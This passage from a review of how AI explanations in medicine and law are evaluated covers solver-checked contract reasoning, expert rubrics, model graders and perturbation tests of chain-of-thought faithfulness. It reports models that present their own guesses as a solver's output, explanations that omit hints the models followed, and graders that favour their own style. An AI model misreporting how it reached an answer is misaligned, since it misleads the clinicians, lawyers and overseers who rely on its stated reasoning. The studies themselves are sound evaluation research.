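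To test whether the code itself helped, they trained another model on the same questions, with answers that a language model had written directly from the guideline text. MedGuideX scored 2.2 and 3.3 points higher than this model on the two tests they compared. They also tested the models on 100 cases from guidelines left out of training, and let them read the relevant passage. Each case came in three versions: the original, one with a change that should not affect the recommendation, and one with a change that should. The table gives the results in per cent.

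| Model | Correct action | Original and changed recommendation both correct | Correct action with a correct written path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.7 | 35 | 50–52 |
| Trained on answers from the text | 64.3 | 41 | 55–56 |
| MedGuideX-9B | 68.3 | 51 | 59–60 |

MedGuideX improved most where a changed finding should change the treatment. However, its scores in the last column are eight or nine points below its accuracy, so in some cases it recommended the right action without correctly stating the facts and the rule behind it. Language models supplied the reference answers and the marks for this test, and doctors might have disagreed with some of them.

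Two physicians also preferred MedGuideX's explanations to GPT-5's in most comparisons that were not ties. But Shen and colleagues had chosen cases that favoured MedGuideX, so this is weak evidence that its explanations are better in general.

Code applies a rule consistently even when the rule is wrong. Shen and colleagues found that the program for urine collection could recommend both a clean catch and a catheter where the guideline called for a catheter alone. The error affected four of the rule's six counterfactual questions. Their automated checks had passed the program because it ran properly and matched its decision tree. The researchers did not estimate how many other programs misstate their guidelines.

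Some counterfactual questions also have no single answer. In one, a rule requires an intensive care unit to act once it reaches three times its usual capacity, which is hidden. The unit has 30 patients and does not have to act. If the count rises to 36, a unit with a capacity of 12 must act but a unit with a capacity of 13 need not, and both capacities fit the original facts. Shen and colleagues found that this ambiguity almost never affected the answer when the hidden fact was a yes or no.

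A model trained on guidelines also learns the rules as they stood when the guidelines were written. The diabetes rule in Shen and colleagues' example comes from a 2010 document. With retrieval, a hospital can replace an old guideline and the model will receive the new one. A model that learned the old rule in training may keep applying it without citing a source that would show the rule's age.

### Checking contract clauses with a solver

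Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, used formal logic to test what follows from clauses in confidentiality agreements. Their solver was Z3, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Given a clause P and a statement H about the contract, there are three possible results:

- Entailed: P and "not H" cannot both be true.
- Contradicted: P and H cannot both be true.
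- Neutral: neither combination is impossible.

In one example, a contract clause lets the recipient use confidential information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The statement to be tested against it is that the recipient may not use the information for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. The result is "neutral", even though the two look equivalent, because the parties might have settled the purpose in an email. The clause could then be true and the statement false. If the contract also said that the agreement states the purpose of disclosure, the result would be "entailed".

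Wang and colleagues compared three main methods on 610 examples. In plain classification, the model read the text and chose a label. In the other two, it first translated the clause and the statement into logic. In one of these, the model then gave a label itself and presented it as the solver's result. In the other, the Z3 solver ran the code. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 48%.

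| Model | Plain classification | Model imitating the solver | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

They identify three ways the formal methods failed. The next table illustrates these with variations on the clause about permitted purposes. The errors are invented to fit the study's descriptions.

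| Clause | Correct result | Error | Name of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only for the purpose of disclosure | Neutral | The model answers "entailed" and presents this as the solver's result, but Z3 returns "neutral" | Scope laundering |
| The agreement states a purpose, and every use must serve it | Entailed | The model overlooks "every use" in its own formula and answers "neutral", but Z3 returns "entailed" | Implicit constraint blindness |
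| The same clause | Entailed | The model writes faulty code, so Z3 returns nothing | Program synthesis failure |

Scope laundering was common, with rates from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding examples with invalid code lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%. Implicit constraint blindness was much rarer, at 0.7% to 4.4%. The rate of faulty code varied most between models. After three rounds of repairs, all of Claude's programs ran, but 28.7% of Llama's were still unusable.

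For all five models, imitating the solver was more accurate than running it because accuracy depends only on the final label. Suppose a contract states the purpose of disclosure, but the model leaves that sentence out of its translation. Z3 then wrongly returns "neutral", because that is what follows from the formulas. The model has read the contract, so it may correctly answer "entailed" even though its formulas don't support that label. Claude's scores imply that on at least 8.5% of the examples, Claude was right and Z3, working from the same translation, was wrong.

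A lawyer who checked the formulas in such a case would be checking something that did not produce the answer. Z3's result does follow from the formulas, but it is only as reliable as the translation. When translating a clause about returning documents, one model added obligations that the contract did not contain. A solver can reason correctly from such obligations and still reach a conclusion that the contract does not support.

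Strict logic also differs from the way lawyers read contracts. When Wang and colleagues relabelled examples from an existing dataset, they changed 71 from "entailed" to "neutral" because the conclusion needed an unstated assumption. Their two annotators agreed on 81% of labels, and most disagreements were about whether a clause was enough to support the statement. Many lawyers would accept some of these assumptions without comment, so a "neutral" result does not necessarily mean the ordinary reading is wrong.

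Wang and colleagues suggest using the solver to find the smallest set of assumptions that would change a neutral result, and then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. In the example about permitted purposes, the lawyer would only have to check whether the agreement states the purpose of disclosure.

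## How experts judge an explanation, and whether a model can judge for them

Researchers can use a search to check whether a source exists, and a solver to check whether a conclusion follows from a set of formulas. Neither method measures the overall quality of an explanation, so researchers also ask doctors and lawyers to rate it, compare it with a colleague's reasoning or mark it against a list of criteria. Because experts are slow and expensive, many studies now use a model grader, a language model that scores another model's work.

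### Rating a whole explanation

Medical teachers already had scales for grading written reasoning. One of them, R-IDEA, is for doctors' notes on new patients. It awards up to 10 points across four parts of the note:

- a summary that interprets the patient's findings
- the differential diagnosis
- the explanation of the leading diagnosis
- the explanation of the alternatives

For the woman who became breathless after her hip operation, a note with only "probably a clot in the lung" would score very low. A high-scoring note would connect the swollen calf and recent surgery to a clot, and explain why the clear X-ray counts against pneumonia.

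*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, on 20 teaching cases that reveal information in four stages. Two physicians used R-IDEA to score the 80 responses. According to the 2024 preprint, o1-preview got full marks on 78, compared with 47 for GPT-4, 28 for senior physicians and 16 for doctors in training.

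A 2024 model nearly always gets full marks on R-IDEA, so the scale can't show whether later models reason better. R-IDEA also measures how fully a note sets out its reasoning. A doctor who recognises the disease and writes two lines loses points even if their reasoning was just as good, whereas a model can easily write out all four parts. This probably explains some of the gap between 78 and 28.

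In *PROSLEX*, Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked four models which sections of the Indian Penal Code applied to the facts of a case, and why. Legal experts then rated 49 explanations from each model on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the section the model chose) to 4 (fully supportive of it).

| Model | Rated 0 | Rated 2 or 3 | Rated 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 2 | 47 | 3.91 |
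| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 1 | 2 | 46 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 | 0 | 43 | 3.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 | 1 | 38 | 3.16 |

Nearly every rating is a 4 or a 0, and Llama's zeros include cases where it wrote no explanation. Without the zeros, Llama would average 3.97 and Claude 4.00, both above GPT-4. The averages therefore mostly reflect how often each model failed completely, and are weak evidence about which one argues best.

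The scale also measures only whether the explanation fits the chosen section, so a model could get a 4 for a good argument about the wrong law. Some of the printed ratings are hard to understand. Section 201 punishes people who make evidence of a crime disappear. One explanation for choosing it was about extra compensation in a land dispute and got a 4, while another was about handing part of a severed head to the accused and got a 0. The first rating must be a mistake by the rater or a printing error. A second rating would probably have exposed it, but Adhikary and colleagues give no figure for agreement between raters on these scores.

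### Physicians and lay readers

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' ratings of models' answers with those of lay readers. Three models each wrote short answers to the same 30 questions from a public forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five physicians and ten lay readers rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the average ratings.

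| Quality | Raters | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | Physicians | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Medical accuracy | Physicians | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness | Physicians | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Appropriate urgency | Physicians | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Potential harm (lower is better) | Physicians | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Clear steps to take | Lay readers | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
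| Ease of understanding | Lay readers | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Trustworthiness | Lay readers | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

The physicians found the three models' answers about equally logical but not equally accurate or complete. Lay readers trusted all three models almost equally, though they noticed that ChatGPT gave clearer steps to take. They found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand, although the physicians thought those answers were the least complete.

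Lay readers seem better at judging whether an answer is logical than whether it is true. Their trust in ChatGPT's answers rose with physicians' ratings of logic (r = 0.50) but was unrelated to the ratings of accuracy (r = 0.03). Trust in Gemini's answers rose with both ratings, while trust in Claude's was only weakly related to either. Afolabi and colleagues calculated 45 correlations, each from just 30 answers, so a couple would probably look significant by chance.

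The differences in completeness may partly reflect length. The prompt asked for concise answers without unnecessary detail, and Claude had a limit of 300 tokens. The physicians' scores also measure soundness rather than faithfulness, which readers can't judge from the text alone. Afolabi and colleagues nevertheless present the scores as measures of faithfulness.

The raters agreed only moderately. Afolabi and colleagues report an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. It was 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the lay readers. These figures describe the average of a whole panel, and one person's rating is much less reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a single rater:

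r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

Here R is the reliability of the panel's average and k is the number of raters. For the physicians, r is 0.49 / (5 − 4 × 0.49), or about 0.16, and for the lay readers it is about 0.09. A panel can compare models over 30 questions, but a hospital can learn very little from one physician's rating of one answer.

### Comparing the steps with an expert's own

Raters may disagree because each has a different idea of a good explanation. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving them, or a model grader, an expert's reasoning to compare with the model's. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025) takes that reasoning from more than 14,000 published case reports, in which clinicians explain how they reached a diagnosis. Its main measure of reasoning is recall:

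recall = clinician's reasons that the model also gives / all the clinician's reasons

Recall is the share of a doctor's reasons that the model also gives, so a model that mentions three of a doctor's five reasons for suspecting a clot scores 60%. DeepSeek-R1 gave 64% of the clinicians' reasons and got 48% of the diagnoses right. Recall does not penalise false or irrelevant additions, so a model can raise it by writing more. It can also underrate a model that reaches the diagnosis by another valid route.

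In *ASCENT*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare the disorders a model proposes at each stage of a case, before all the evidence is in. They divided American licensing exam questions into stages such as the patient's history, the physical examination and the laboratory results. For each stage, clinicians wrote or reviewed a list of suspected disorders with reasons. The model receives the findings so far and the clinicians' earlier suspicions, then proposes its own list of disorders.

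GPT-4.1 then compares each suspicion with the clinicians' and classifies it as correct, too specific, too broad or otherwise wrong. If the clinicians wrote "respiratory disorder" and the model wrote "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease", the model's answer is too specific. If they wrote "lupus nephritis" and the model wrote "glomerulonephritis", a wider group of kidney diseases, the answer is too broad. The final measure is an F1 score, which penalises both wrong suspicions and missed ones.

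OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, with 0.72 overall, 0.66 at the first stage and 0.76 from the third stage on. GPT-5.2, a newer general model, scored only 0.53. It named 65% of the disorders the clinicians suspected, but only 44% of the disorders it named matched theirs. The lower score does not show that GPT-5.2 is worse at diagnosis than o3-mini, because it may have named a particular disease where the clinicians preferred a general category. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the right level of detail can be subjective.

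Model graders also differ on this. When GPT-5.2 regraded 313 of the suspicions, it gave the same verdict as GPT-4.1 on 84%. But it accepted 21 of the 51 that GPT-4.1 had marked too specific, and the F1 score rose by 0.08. Several models in the study have F1 scores closer together than that. Choi and colleagues conclude that their rankings are stable, but the 313 suspicions seem to come from o3-mini alone, since the share that GPT-4.1 accepted equals o3-mini's precision. Regrading one model's answers can't show whether the models' ranking would change.

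DeepSeek-R1 drafted the reference answers for 558 of the 1,238 original questions, and the reviewers left 57% of its drafts unchanged. When DeepSeek-R1 was later tested, it came second, with a score of 0.65. Its score may be higher because some of the reference answers share its phrasing and level of detail.

In a further test, Choi and colleagues replaced the clinicians' earlier suspicions with the model's own. The score for o3-mini fell from 0.72 to 0.10, which they attribute to early errors carrying forward. But the score also fell at the first stage, from 0.66 to 0.14, where there are no earlier suspicions to carry forward, so something else about the test must also have changed.

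In law, comparing a model's reasoning with an expert's can expose a right answer reached for a wrong reason. For the Indian cases, experts marked the passages that made each section of the Code apply. In one case, GPT-4 correctly chose the section on rioting but relied on a passage about a scuffle outside a hospital. The experts had marked a later passage, which alleged that the accused led a group that assaulted one doctor and threatened other staff. Rioting in Indian law requires an unlawful assembly of at least five people, so a scuffle is not enough.

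Software that counts shared words is a poor substitute for expert judgment. Llama's explanations ranked second on every automatic measure that Adhikary and colleagues used, but the experts gave them the lowest average score.

### Marking an answer with a rubric

A rubric divides the judgment into separate criteria, each of which an answer either meets or does not. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, recruited 182 professionals in law and finance to write 1,100 questions based on their work, with 10 to 30 criteria for each. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEXRUBRIC*, use 12,337 criteria written by legal experts for 649 questions on Chinese law. Most of these questions come from real users' queries, and 176 are exam-style questions that experts wrote. Both benchmarks give each criterion a weight between −10 and 10. In PRBench, 8 to 10 points mark something essential, 4 to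 7 something important and 1 to 3 a useful extra. Negative weights mark faults on the same scale. The score for an answer is:

score = points for all the criteria it meets / sum of the positive points

A fault counts as a criterion that the answer "meets", so its negative points reduce the total.

Chen and colleagues print a marked answer about counterfeit cigarettes. Zhang had trademark labels printed, Lei organised the production of the cigarettes and Shu posted them. The question is whether Lei and Shu committed the crime of illegally making or selling trademark labels. A model grader, Qwen3.6-27B, marked the answer as follows:

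| Criterion | Points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cites Article 215 of the Criminal Law and explains that the crime concerns the labels, not the goods | 9 | Met |
| Distinguishes Zhang's dealings with labels from Lei's and Shu's dealings with cigarettes | 9 | Met |
| Concludes clearly, without conditions, that neither Lei nor Shu committed this crime | 7 | Met |
| Points out another crime that they may have committed | 7 | Not met |
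| Explains the offence, analyses the conduct and gives a conclusion | 6 | Met |

The answer gets 31 of 38 points, or 82%. A lawyer can see where it lost the other 7 points, which a rating of "4 out of 5" would not show.

However, two of the verdicts are doubtful. According to the grader's notes, the answer concluded that Lei and Shu "usually" did not commit the crime unless further evidence showed that they took part in making or trading the labels. The third criterion excludes conditional conclusions, so a strict marker would give no points for this one. The answer also described the conduct as closer to selling counterfeit goods, according to the notes, and a generous marker might accept that for the fourth criterion. The same answer would score 63% from a strict marker and 100% from a generous one.

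Setting the weights also involves legal judgment. On these five criteria, an answer that reached the wrong conclusion but named another possible crime would still get 31 points. A client would care much more about the wrong conclusion.

PRBench's sample legal question shows how hard it is to write a good rubric. A lawyer's client filmed a police officer who had searched his house without a warrant, and now faces a wiretapping charge in New Hampshire. The lawyer asks how best to fight the charge before trial. An answer earns 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a federal appeals court decision on the right to film the police, and 3 for suggesting that the lawyer approach the prosecutor first.

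PRBench's rules forbid repeated criteria. Yet three of the criteria for this question, worth 8 points each, depend on the argument that the officer had no reasonable expectation of going unrecorded, so an answer that overlooks it could lose 24 points. The rubric also treats any mention of defences such as suppressing evidence as critically detrimental, which deducts 8 to 10 points. Some lawyers would at least consider a motion to suppress evidence after a search without a warrant.

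The best models scored about 50% on PRBench's legal questions in late 2025 and 75% on LexRubric in 2026. These percentages are not comparable, because each benchmark's experts decide how much a perfect answer must contain. Chen and colleagues also tested their questions on three Qwen3 models of different sizes. They reviewed questions on which a smaller model beat a larger one or all three scored about the same, and dropped those that still failed to separate the models. This makes the benchmark better at ranking models, but it relies on the assumption that a larger model should score higher.

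### What disagreement means for a score

When Akyürek and colleagues asked a second group of experts whether each criterion was accurate and relevant, they accepted 93.9%. Two experts agreed much less about whether particular answers met the criteria. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the share of verdicts on which two graders agree, and e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Over 101 tasks, the experts' kappa was 0.589. Approving a criterion someone else wrote is evidently easier than deciding whether a long answer satisfies it.

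Chen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.589 between their model grader and three legal experts. The grader and the experts agreed on 79.4% of verdicts, and would have agreed on about 50% by chance. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the experts agreed with each other, so readers cannot tell how much of the disagreement comes from errors by the grader and how much comes from criteria that lawyers interpret differently.

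LexRubric has an average of 19 criteria per question, so 79% agreement means about four disputed verdicts per answer. The errors partly cancel out if some verdicts are too strict and others too generous, but the score can change a lot if they all err in the same direction or if one concerns a criterion worth 10 points. A difference of a few points between two answers therefore means little, and the verdicts behind a large difference are still worth checking.

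Averaging over hundreds of questions removes much of the random error, but it does not correct for how strict a grader is. Chen and colleagues used four models to grade the same answers. LegalOne-8B, a Chinese legal model, scored 65.1% with Qwen3.6-27B as the grader and 55.5% with Kimi K2.6. The ranking of the 18 models barely changed, and each of the other three graders agreed with Qwen3.6-27B on the order of about 99% of pairs of models. A score of 65% is therefore useful for comparing models marked by the same grader, but it does not mean that a lawyer would approve 65% of the answer.

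Even the agreement on order is weaker than it looks, because the 18 models range from 6% to 75% and most pairs are easy to put in order. When Chen and colleagues compared the grader's ranking of six models with the experts' rankings, agreement fell to 90% of pairs. Six models make only 15 pairs, so 90% agreement means one or two reversals per expert.

### Model graders against experts

On PRBench, some model graders agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. The average kappa with the two experts was 0.603 for OpenAI's o4-mini and 0.605 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.589 between the experts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower average kappa, 0.535. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper to run.

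This is good evidence that a model can apply an expert's criteria, but not that it could have written them. To award the 10 points for *Glik v. Cunniffe*, the grader only has to find the case in the answer. The expert who wrote the criterion had to know that the case exists, applies in New Hampshire and helps the client.

Models that grade medical explanations also seem to do well when they are given an expert's reasoning. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 questions with reasoning steps written by experts. A model grader checks another model's reasoning against these steps, and its scores correlated strongly with those of human experts. Correlation is a weaker test than agreement, though, because a grader that scored every explanation 20 points higher than the experts did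 would still correlate perfectly with them.

Long legal writing has proved harder to grade. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice test of procurement law, but none passed the second part, which requires writing a judgment. Other models also graded the judgments, and their marks often differed from those of the official examiners.

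### A grader that marks its own style

The report on Domaino1s uses a model grader without experts' criteria for each question. Chu and colleagues designed PROOF-Score to measure how well a model explains its answers. GPT-4o reads each explanation and gives it three ratings from 1 to 7:

PROOF-Score = (completeness of reasoning + safety in the field + factual accuracy) / 3

The stock model's average was 6.359, although its predictions about share prices were right only 52% of the time.

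These two results are compatible. An analyst can describe a company accurately, mention every risk and still be wrong about tomorrow's price, which nobody can predict reliably. But an explanation that draws a confident forecast from accurate facts is unsound if those facts don't support it. PROOF-Score has no separate rating for whether they do. An explanation rated 7 for completeness, 7 for safety and 5 for accuracy would average 6.33, close to the model's actual score, even if its conclusion did not follow from its reasons.

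GPT-4o also wrote the traces that Chu and colleagues used to train the model, so it was scoring a model that had learned to write like it. It may have given higher scores to explanations that resembled its own in vocabulary, order of topics and what they covered. It would also be likely to miss any errors that it had passed on through the traces. PROOF-Score alone cannot separate these effects from real improvement.

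A better test would have financial analysts and a model from another developer grade the same explanations, without being told which system wrote them. It would also compare the scores for explanations of right and wrong predictions. If both averaged about 6.4, a high score would not help an investor decide whether to trust a forecast.

### Which judgments to delegate

A model grader is most useful for narrow questions whose answers an expert has already supplied. In the dispute over the bakery's oven, it could check whether an explanation states that the six-year limit runs from the breach, gives the date of the breach and concludes that the claim is out of time. It could do this for thousands of explanations and pass the doubtful ones to a lawyer. It can also rank models whose explanations differ widely in quality, if experts have marked a sample and it is known how closely they agree with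 each other.

Experts still have to choose the criteria and decide how much each matters. They also have to judge whether a diagnosis is too specific for the evidence so far, or whether a scuffle amounts to a riot. Model graders are also worse at detecting omissions than errors. The grader that Zheng and colleagues trained on medical reasoning found nearly all the wrong numbers, but only about half of the missing prerequisites. If a grader helped train the model it is marking, someone else should check a sample of its scores.

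Delegating the marking to a model saves less than delegating the whole job would, because marking is much cheaper than writing the reference answer and the criteria. Chen and colleagues paid each expert about $1.50 per question to mark answers from six models, but $44 to $74 per question to write the reference answer and criteria. Skipping that writing would be risky. If a criterion wrongly stated that the six years run from the discovery of the fault, even a grader that applied it perfectly would mark down every explanation that got the law right.

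## Whether the written steps produced the answer

In the oven case, no reader or grader could tell from the text alone whether the model had applied the six-year rule or followed the user's remark that the claim was "surely too late". To find out, researchers change the question or the steps and run the model again. These perturbation tests give good evidence that models often leave out something that influenced an answer, but weaker evidence that the written steps play no part in producing the answer.

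### How a perturbation test works

Suppose the seller delivered the faulty oven on 3 March 2020 instead of in 2018, and the bakery still sues on 10 March 2025. Only five years have passed, so the claim is in time. A model that applied the rule to the dates should change both its steps and its answer, but a model that followed the remark would probably still answer "out of time". A researcher could also keep the original dates and delete the remark. If the answer then changes, the remark influenced it, and an explanation that never mentioned the remark was unfaithful.

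Tests of this kind on chains of thought largely go back to two 2023 papers, by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues. Barez and colleagues describe both. Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the right answer was always in the same place, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that place even when it was wrong. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Lanham and colleagues changed the written steps. When they deleted "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, the model still answered 12.

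Models trained to reason in steps seem to acknowledge hints that influenced their answers more often than other models do. Barez and colleagues cite a test by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned a planted hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training.

If researchers delete a step from a model's explanation and the answer stays the same, the step may still have contributed to the original answer. A model may have memorized the square root of 144 and also be able to calculate it, so it can still reach 12 when a researcher blocks one of these routes. A changed answer can mislead too, because an explanation with a missing step may look unlike anything the model would write, and that alone could change the answer. Barez and colleagues say that distinguishing this effect from the loss of a step that mattered is an open problem.

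A careful reader can spot some unfaithful explanations without a test. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrongly calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then adds 13, the correct length, to find the perimeter. The correct total can't have come from the steps as written. Other unfaithful explanations show up only when researchers examine the calculations inside the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using memorised patterns for sums of roughly that size, but when asked for its method, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

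### Editing the patient's details

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, collected about 364,000 answers from 14 models, mostly to medical exam questions. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and Llama 3.1 8B correctly chose acetazolamide. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different illness that develops in people who live at high altitude. The model chose acetazolamide again, which may still be the best of the four options because doctors have also used it for the chronic illness, but the model's new steps still described the condition as acute mountain sickness.

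The researchers made similar edits to four sets of questions. They changed the patient's age or sex, reversed words such as "mild" and "acute", and negated findings, such as by changing "reports" to "does not report". For each edit, they recorded whether the new steps mentioned it and whether the answer changed. The table covers 10,615 edited questions answered by 11 open models.

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
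|---|---|---|
| Steps mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Steps did not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues define the decoupling rate as the share of edits after which the steps do not mention the change and the answer stays the same. The rate is 72.9%, and the mountain-sickness case is one of the edits counted in it.

The decoupling rate does not depend much on how the researchers detected mentions of the edit. Their software searched for the new word, or for any negation if the edit was a negation. One researcher checked a sample and found that only about half of the mentions the software had counted were real. When a model was used to grade the steps by meaning, the decoupling rate was 74.3%.

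A more serious problem is that many of these cases may involve no fault. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them both judged that the original answer was still defensible or that the case was ambiguous. A good doctor would therefore usually leave the answer unchanged. A faithful explanation also doesn't have to mention every detail. If a patient's age had no influence on the diagnosis, steps that omit the age accurately report what produced it. Xu and colleagues argue that the steps should reflect the edit anyway, but this asks for more than faithfulness. Their rate counts harmless omissions together with false statements like Llama's.

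The answer changed in 19.5% of cases, and in about 85% of those (16.6 of the 19.5 percentage points) the steps did not mention the edit. The models always chose the most probable next token, so chance should not have changed an answer, and the edit was the only difference in the question. The edit must therefore have influenced the answer without being mentioned, although steps can also reflect an edit indirectly, for instance by dropping a diagnosis that no longer fits. In a sample of 75 changed answers, both clinicians judged 10 to be harmful, including one in which the model's answer changed from a sepsis-like illness to a non-urgent one after an edit to the patient's age or sex.

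Xu and colleagues also edited the steps and had the model continue from the edited version. They cut the steps off halfway, deleted one, altered a number, inserted an irrelevant sentence or swapped two neighbouring steps. For 11 of the 14 models, accuracy changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. Removing the request for steps changed accuracy by a median of only 0.4 points across nine open models.

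These results suggest that the models could answer most of the questions without the particular steps they had written. They don't rule out that the steps influenced the answers, because the question was still in the prompt and a model could write the missing reasoning again. Some edits were also too mild to disrupt the reasoning, such as adding a reminder about the order of operations to a medical explanation. Xu and colleagues call steps "decorative" if they do not drive the answer, and they distinguish this from unfaithfulness, which also requires the steps to misdescribe what drove the answer.

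The choice of models also limits the findings. The 11 open models have at most 14 billion parameters, and all 14 models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers kept only the answers, not the steps, from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so they could not calculate a decoupling rate for these three. Among the open models, the rate ranged from 25.6% for Meditron-7B to 95.9% for BioMistral-7B. Meditron-7B changed its answer after most edits and got only 24% of the original questions right, while BioMistral-7B writes very short explanations. HuatuoGPT-o1 had a rate of 79.5% despite its training on medical reasoning, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 50.9%.

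Exam questions may also be a poor test of whether the written steps matter. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that models need written steps on hard problems, where they cannot hold the whole calculation internally, but not on easy ones. If so, a model's answer could depend more on its written steps in a difficult differential diagnosis than in a question about one drug.

### Redacted evidence, answer positions and hints

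Afolabi and colleagues tested larger commercial models. They ran three perturbation tests on ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions from MedQA. They also collected ratings from physicians and lay readers.

For the first test, each model answered in up to five steps and had to quote, in every step, the words of the question it was relying on. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time in the question with the word "REDACTED" and ran the model again. Causal density is the average share of these redactions that changed the answer:

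causal density = (c₁/T₁ + c₂/T₂ + … + c_N/T_N) / N

Causal density is the average of c/T over N questions, where T is the number of steps the model gave for a question and c is the number of redactions that changed its answer. Suppose the model gives three steps for one question and five for another. If one of the three redactions changes the first answer and none of the five changes the second, the causal density is (1/3 + 0/5) / 2, or about 17%.

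The second test was a version of Turpin and colleagues' experiment. The prompt contained three worked examples whose correct answer was always B, followed by a question whose correct answer was not B. For the third test, the researchers added a hint that named a wrong option as the correct answer.

| Result | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redactions that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
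| Redactions that made a right answer wrong | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Redactions that made a wrong answer right | 31% | 14% | 22% |
| Chose B after examples that pointed to it wrongly | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Followed the wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

Afolabi and colleagues take the low causal density as a sign that many steps did not drive the answer, but a faithful explanation can also have a low causal density. They removed evidence from the question, not steps from the reasoning, and the evidence was often redundant. One question describes a baby boy with repeated infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together indicate Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease. Redacting "recurrent bacterial infections" removes very little, because the next sentence mentions that he has been in hospital several times with bacterial infections.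 Even without that sentence, a doctor could make the diagnosis from the hair and the blood cells. A doctor who had used all three clues would therefore give the same answer after the redaction, and her causal density would be low even if she had explained her reasoning faithfully.

They also point out that redactions corrected wrong answers more often than they made right ones wrong. This is weak evidence, partly because ChatGPT-5 originally got 92 of the 100 questions right, so its figure of 31% comes from only eight questions. Models also tend to be unsure about the questions they get wrong, and running them again could change some of those answers without any redaction. The researchers used the models' default settings, which generally allow some randomness.

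The position test had almost no effect. Newer models may be less sensitive to such patterns than GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 were, or the questions may have been too easy for the pattern to matter. No explanation mentioned the position of the answers, but an explanation can be faithful even if it leaves out something that had no influence.

The hint test provides much stronger evidence. The hint lowered accuracy from 87–91% to 13–26%, so it clearly determined many of the answers. ChatGPT-5's and Gemini's explanations never mentioned it and instead gave two to four sentences of reasoning about the patient. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations but was no less likely to follow it in those cases. The software detected mentions by looking for phrases containing the word "hint", so it could have missed other acknowledgements. The hint was also a bare statement at the end of an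 exam question, and pressure from a professional or an authority might affect a model differently.

Medical images raise the same problem. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays and the accompanying text, then examined the explanations of six models that read both. Changes to the text shifted the explanations more than changes to the image did. The study also scored attribution, which is whether an explanation credits what influenced the answer. Commercial models scored 25.0% and open models 1.4%, although some of the open models answered just as accurately. Four radiologists' scores agreed fairly well with the automatic evaluator's on attribution, but only weakly on whether the explanations sounded suitably confident.

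### Changing the legal authority

A lawyer who reads that a claim fails "under section 5" will assume section 5 contributed to the conclusion. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested this assumption on seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They kept the facts of a case the same, changed the legal authority the model had to consider, and checked whether the model's verdict changed.

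In their illustration, prison staff read a prisoner's private medical letters without his consent. The model must decide whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It then gets the same facts and must decide whether they violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that takes the article into account should probably find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

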